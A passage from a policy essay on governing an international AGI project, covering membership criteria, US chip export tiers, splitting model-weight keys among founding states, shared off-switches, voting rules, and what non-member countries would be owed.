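| Promise not to train frontier models outside the project | Could pass | Could pass | Could pass | Could pass, at a high cost |
| Top tier of the US chip rule of January 2025 | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Amodei's coalition would start with democracies. India would pass a test based on competitive elections but might fail one that also covered press freedom and minority rights, so the founders would have to specify which test applied. The UAE would fail both tests, even though the US now lets the Emirati government import advanced chips without a licence.

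MacAskill chose the nine founding countries in his plan for their intelligence ties and chipmaking. Forethought concedes that such a group is "unrepresentative and unjust" to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to give other countries some control over AGI.

Taiwan has more power over chips than any of the founders except perhaps the United States and the Netherlands, but the plan leaves it out of the founding group to protect relations with China. According to the footnotes in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, Taiwan could invest as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses in the World Trade Organization (WTO), and might get its shares at a reduced price for providing chip factories. It would still have no founder's vote and no part of the key to the weights, which is a large concession to ask of the project's most important supplier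 when nobody knows whether China would join.

Any country can apply to buy shares, but the members can vote to reject an applicant even if it has the money and accepts the rules. India, the UAE and China would all need the members' approval.

Hausenloy and colleagues make membership of MAGIC conditional on a promise not to train frontier models outside it. Most countries would give up nothing by promising this, because they could not train such a model anyway. China would have to close its own programme. The coalition would therefore gain many members quickly, but its success depends on the few countries for which the promise is a major sacrifice.

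A laboratory of middle powers could give each member rights in proportion to its contribution. Abecassis and colleagues cite CERN's payment system as a model for this option. Proportional rights are fair to the countries that pay, but a poor country would get the least access even if it had the most to gain from better medicine or schooling.

### Three tiers for chips

The most detailed attempt to grade countries' access to AI was an American rule that never took full effect. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that in effect sorted countries into three tiers.

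The top tier had 18 partners. Each needed measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and an "ecosystem" that would encourage its firms to use AI in the common interests of the United States and its allies. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow the rules. The list included Taiwan and all eight allies that MacAskill would make founders. It included only 10 of the 27 EU countries and left out Poland and Luxembourg, which have since helped found the European Future AI Initiative.

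China was in the bottom tier with other countries under American arms embargoes, and officials would deny its applications by default. All remaining countries, including India and the UAE, were in the middle tier. The rule set limits for that tier in units of processing performance, which 3DTested's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* converts into numbers of Nvidia H100 processors.

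| Buyer in a middle-tier country | Limit, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| One customer, without a licence | About 1,700 a year |
| All buyers with ordinary licences, 2025 to 2027 | About 50,000 per country |
| The same buyers, if their government gave security assurances | Up to about 100,000 per country |
| One approved data-centre company, by 2027 | About 320,000 per country |

The bureau set the limits for approved companies to keep their clusters about 12 months behind what the most advanced models needed. A middle-tier country could therefore have a great deal of computing power, as long as companies vetted by Washington owned it. The ordinary limit of 50,000 chips would have covered less than a third of what the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE can power.

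The rule also limited where companies could build. An American company approved to build data centres worldwide had to keep at least half its AI computing in the United States and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside the top tier. A coalition could copy this limit to reduce what one host government can seize or switch off.

The US government decided which tier a country belonged to. A middle-tier government could negotiate security assurances to double its limit, but the US government judged whether those assurances were good enough. The Commerce, State, Energy and Defense departments were to set the limits for later years.

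On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the AI Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security objected to the burden on American companies and to the damage from downgrading dozens of countries to "second-tier status". The second objection would apply to almost any public ranking of friendly countries, including a coalition's list of founders. The bureau promised a replacement but had still not formally repealed the old rule by early 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

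### From tiers to individual deals

In late February 2026 the administration circulated a draft rule that would have made some foreign buyers invest in the United States. It withdrew the draft in March, and an official told Reuters that the rule had never got beyond an early stage, as Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports. In March the Commerce Department invited groups of American companies to propose complete packages of AI technology for export, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026).

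Meanwhile, individual countries gained easier access to chips. The UAE went from the middle tier to licence-free chips for its government in 18 months. Since January 2026 the US Commerce Department has also considered some chip exports to China case by case, under strict conditions, rather than presuming refusal, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Baker McKenzie links this change to President Trump's decision to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 and similar chips if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue.

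Deals suit countries that have something Washington wants at the time. A published list of tests is less flexible, but it lets a country without money or a strategic location see what it would have to change. The 2025 tests were too vague to help much with this, because nobody can measure whether a country's "ecosystem" serves American interests.

The 2025 rule covered chips and the weights of the most advanced closed models. It put no new limits on using a model through an app or an API, which the bureau presented as a way for the whole world to keep benefiting. The June 2026 suspension restricted this kind of use and had no tiers, so a Canadian hospital needed the same licence as a Chinese company. The G7's "trusted partners" idea would have brought tiers back, this time for models.

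A scheme of that kind would protect its members only if it also limited the supplier's discretion. A government may need to cut off a dangerous model within hours, and its allies are unlikely to persuade it to give up that power. But the government could agree to give written reasons, to let the restriction lapse after two weeks unless renewed, and to accept review by a panel it did not appoint. A hospital can plan for a two-week interruption much more easily than for one of unknown length.

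### Losing good standing

MacAskill's plan would treat non-member countries according to their behaviour, not their form of government. A country that trained AI models above the compute limit or attacked members would lose its good standing, and with it all AI-related trade.

Members would decide by a two-thirds vote whether a country is in good standing, and the draft treaty has no appeal procedure. It is unclear what would happen if they could not agree. The United States can block a two-thirds vote by itself, so it can protect any country if the vote is needed to remove good standing, or exclude any country if the vote is needed to grant it. One added sentence in the treaty could settle which rule applies, and outsiders should insist on it.

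The grounds for expulsion also need to be more precise. The draft refers to "other aggressive action", which could mean a missile strike or a ban on mineral exports. Most large countries also carry out cyber-espionage against one another, so members could find a reason to expel almost any of them. The penalty is severe for such a vaguely defined offence, since a ban on AI-related trade would cover most trade once AI was part of most products.

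The WTO offers a partial model for appeals. A panel's ruling stands unless every member, including the country that won, agrees to reject it. A similar panel could judge whether a country had trained an illegal model. But powerful members can obstruct such a system. The WTO's appeals body stopped hearing cases in 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

Any country that accepted the ban could join MAGIC. In some versions of the proposal, members could use computing power remotely through a "compute bank", which would monitor how they used it. Hausenloy and colleagues do not specify who could refuse a request for access.

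### Dividing the key among nine governments

A project needs a way to stop its strongest member from ignoring its decision about who may use a model. Forethought would encrypt the weights and give each of the nine founders a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six founders agreed.

The method it names is Shamir's Secret Sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. In a simple example, the secret is the number 7, and two of three people must agree to reveal it. Someone draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives each person one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the axis at 7. One person can't, because the lines through a single point cross the axis at every possible height.

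To require six people, the project would replace the line with a curve whose highest power is x^5, because six points are needed to determine such a curve. Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which five people who pool their points learn nothing about the secret, however much computing power they have. The secret would normally be the key that decrypts the weights, and this key is much shorter than the weights. Every founder could then store the whole encrypted file.

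Any six of the nine founders can unlock the model, so any four can block the others by refusing. The Five Eyes countries could block the others, but they would need at least one of the four chip countries (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) to unlock the model. The four chip countries could also block the Five Eyes if all four refused.

Any six of the eight allied founders could also unlock the model without the United States. They would have no legal right to do this, because the United States could veto any decision to deploy a model or release its weights. But if it abandoned the treaty, the allies could run the latest shared model on the half of the project's computing located in their countries. This may be the plan's best protection against the allies being excluded.

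Dividing the key also makes theft harder. In the earlier illustration, a spy service had a 2 per cent chance each year of stealing any given copy of the weights, and about a 60 per cent chance of getting at least one of nine copies over five years. If it had to steal six parts of a key instead, with the same chance for each, its chance of success would be about 1 in 20,000, so a sensible spy service would target the running model instead.

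### When the model is running

Existing methods for computing with encrypted data are far too slow for a frontier model, so its weights must be decrypted for chips to run it at a useful speed. Once six founders have unlocked the weights, the host state controls a building that contains a working copy. The same would be true of a Gulf government that hosted the model.

The weights are vulnerable even earlier, during training. They change constantly, and the company training the model has them before anyone encrypts the final version. If that company is American and trains the model in the United States, the allies have to trust it not to keep a copy.

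Hardware can narrow these gaps but can't yet close them. Some AI chips on sale in 2026 can protect a model from other software on the machine and prove to a distant user which program they are running. These features, called confidential computing, are useful against a hacker or a curious employee but weaker against a government that can open the machines, attach probes and spend months on the attack. Abecassis and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that advances in hardware security might one day make foreign-hosted computing safer. Forethought proposes dividing the weights only "if technically feasible".

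### How many governments should it take to stop the project?

Forethought's second safeguard would give the leaders of all nine founding countries access to off-switches for the data centres. The plan doesn't specify how many leaders would have to act together.

If any one government could switch the project off, New Zealand could stop a project that costs hundreds of billions of dollars. The eight allies own an average of about 2 per cent each, so an ally that stopped the project would bear only about 2 per cent of the lost profit. It could threaten to do so to demand a larger share or a favour in an unrelated dispute. An outside power could also try to stop the project by bribing, threatening or hacking the weakest of the nine governments.

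A quorum reduces this risk but makes the switch less reliable in a real emergency. Suppose each founder has an independent 3 per cent chance each year of using the switch wrongly, through error, blackmail or hacking. Suppose also that if the United States tried to seize the project, each of the eight allies would have an even chance of acting in time.

| Governments needed to stop the project | Chance of a wrongful stop in a year | Chance that the allies stop a seizure |
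|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | Over 99% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 96% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 86% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 64% |

On these numbers, a quorum of two or three is much better than a quorum of one or four. Real governments would consult one another, which makes both joint rescues and joint mistakes more likely than the table shows, but a small quorum should still be better than a single switch.

The host can defeat a switch that works by sending a stop signal by cutting the cable first. A better design would make the chips stop unless they received fresh permission every few days. Blocking that permission would stop the chips, and the host could not forge it, provided it couldn't tamper with the chips. If seven of the nine had to renew the permission, any three could stop the project by refusing.

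Forethought thinks the United States would plausibly reject shared switches. In a milder version, which Lukas Finnveden suggested and Forethought describes in its footnotes, each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the eight allies owned all the chips outside the United States, they could destroy half of the project's computing power. In the earlier illustration, the allies had to be able to destroy 37.6 per cent of what the United States could get alone. Half would be enough if the value of the lead depended on the project's chips, but it would be much less adequate if American companies had many more chips elsewhere.

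In this version, the threat doesn't weaken once the allies have delivered their supplies, as a threat to withhold chips does. An ally with an equal share of the foreign half could destroy only about 6 per cent of the total, which is too little for effective blackmail. But by carrying out the threat, the allies would destroy the computers they needed to carry on without the United States.

### Speed and consent

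Members also have to decide what to train, when to release it and how to spend the money. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes argue in *Voting Rules in International Organizations* (2014) that every major voting system is unsatisfactory because efficient decisions are hard to combine with protection for each member.

Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) compares nearly 20 bodies. It describes itself as rough, and much of it comes from conversations with language models, but the general pattern is familiar. When each country has a veto, as is often the case in security bodies such as NATO, countries join readily and comply well, but decisions are slow. Majority voting is faster, but powerful countries dislike being outvoted. The United States refused to join the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea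 mining, after failing to get votes weighted in its favour. Weighted votes attract powerful countries, but weaker ones are at greater risk of exploitation and comply less.

Applied to MacAskill's nine founders, the main rules give these results.

| Rule | Who can take a decision | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | All nine together | Any one |
| One country, one vote | Any five | Any five |
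| Votes weighted by ownership, simple majority | The United States alone | The United States alone |
| Two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders | The United States and five allies, plus any other votes they need | The United States, or any four founders |

The last rule is a double majority. The EU uses one for most of its laws, which normally need the support of 55 per cent of member countries, representing 65 per cent of the population. At least four countries have to vote against a law to block it, so that the three largest can't block one alone. MacAskill's version lets the United States block decisions alone, a power it would probably require before joining.

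Each extra signature takes time. Suppose each of nine governments takes ten days on average to reply, with many answering within a week and a few taking a month or more (an exponential distribution). The sixth reply would arrive after about 10 days on average, which is no slower than waiting for one particular government, such as the American one. The ninth would arrive after about 28 days, so a coalition three months ahead of its rivals would lose almost a third of its lead on one unanimous decision.

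Members can also use different rules for different decisions. ITER, the international fusion project, gives the EU about 46 per cent of the votes and its six other members about 9 per cent each, but requires unanimity for the budget and for admitting new members. An AI project has good reason to make stopping easier than starting. Releasing the weights should need a double majority because it can't be undone. Since a pause is reversible, three members could be allowed to impose one for two weeks, and it would then end unless six voted to extend it. A minority could still waste time with repeated pauses, so the treaty would have to limit how often each member could ask for one.

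Posner and Sykes favour a more unusual rule, quadratic voting, in which members buy votes and the cost is the square of the number bought. Ten votes on one issue cost 100 times as much as one vote, so a member would spend heavily only on what it cared about most. This could protect the Dutch, for example, in a vote on chipmaking tools. Posner and Sykes acknowledge that the rule may be too new to adopt, and a treaty on such a powerful technology is a poor place to try it first.

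### What outsiders would be owed

Most of the world would be outside a small coalition but would share the dangers of its AI. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers the extreme case, in which AI improves so quickly that the first project to build AGI effectively becomes a world government. It concludes that countries outside the project would then need major benefits and credible reassurance about their sovereignty.

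MacAskill's plan promises outsiders more than the others do. Besides profits, trade and access to models, it offers them a "fair share of newly-valuable resources". Members would also promise not to use AI to persecute people within their own borders. MAGIC would offer countries outside it no benefits and would not let them buy AI chips, but they could join whenever they accepted the ban.

The reserved shares would be small per person. If every country outside the nine founders qualified for part of the 10 per cent set aside for good standing, India would get about 1 per cent of the project for nearly 1.5 billion people. The United States, with about 340 million people, would own 52 per cent. The average American's stake would be more than 100 times that of the average person outside the founding countries. Americans would have invested in the project and the outsiders would not have, which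 justifies some of the difference. But the outsiders would have given up their right to train frontier models and would share the risk of the project losing control of its AI.

The promises would also be easy to break, because members can amend the treaty by a two-thirds vote and could reduce the outsiders' benefits without asking them. A better treaty would require a majority of the countries in good standing to approve any such change. It could also let those countries appoint inspectors to the data centres, since outsiders would have little reason to trust a promise not to use AI against other countries if they couldn't check it.

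If the project discovers that a model can break widely used software or help to make a new disease, it should give the warning and the remedy to every country, including non-members and those that have broken the rules. Withholding them would punish hospital patients for their government's conduct, and an attack or epidemic could spread from an unprotected country to the members.

A larger coalition would leave fewer countries outside, and more of its members would have reasons to object to cutting those countries off. India, for example, might oppose cutting off its neighbours in South Asia if it had a vote. None of MacAskill's nine founding countries is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, so the countries with the most to lose from a cut-off would have no founding member from their own region to object.
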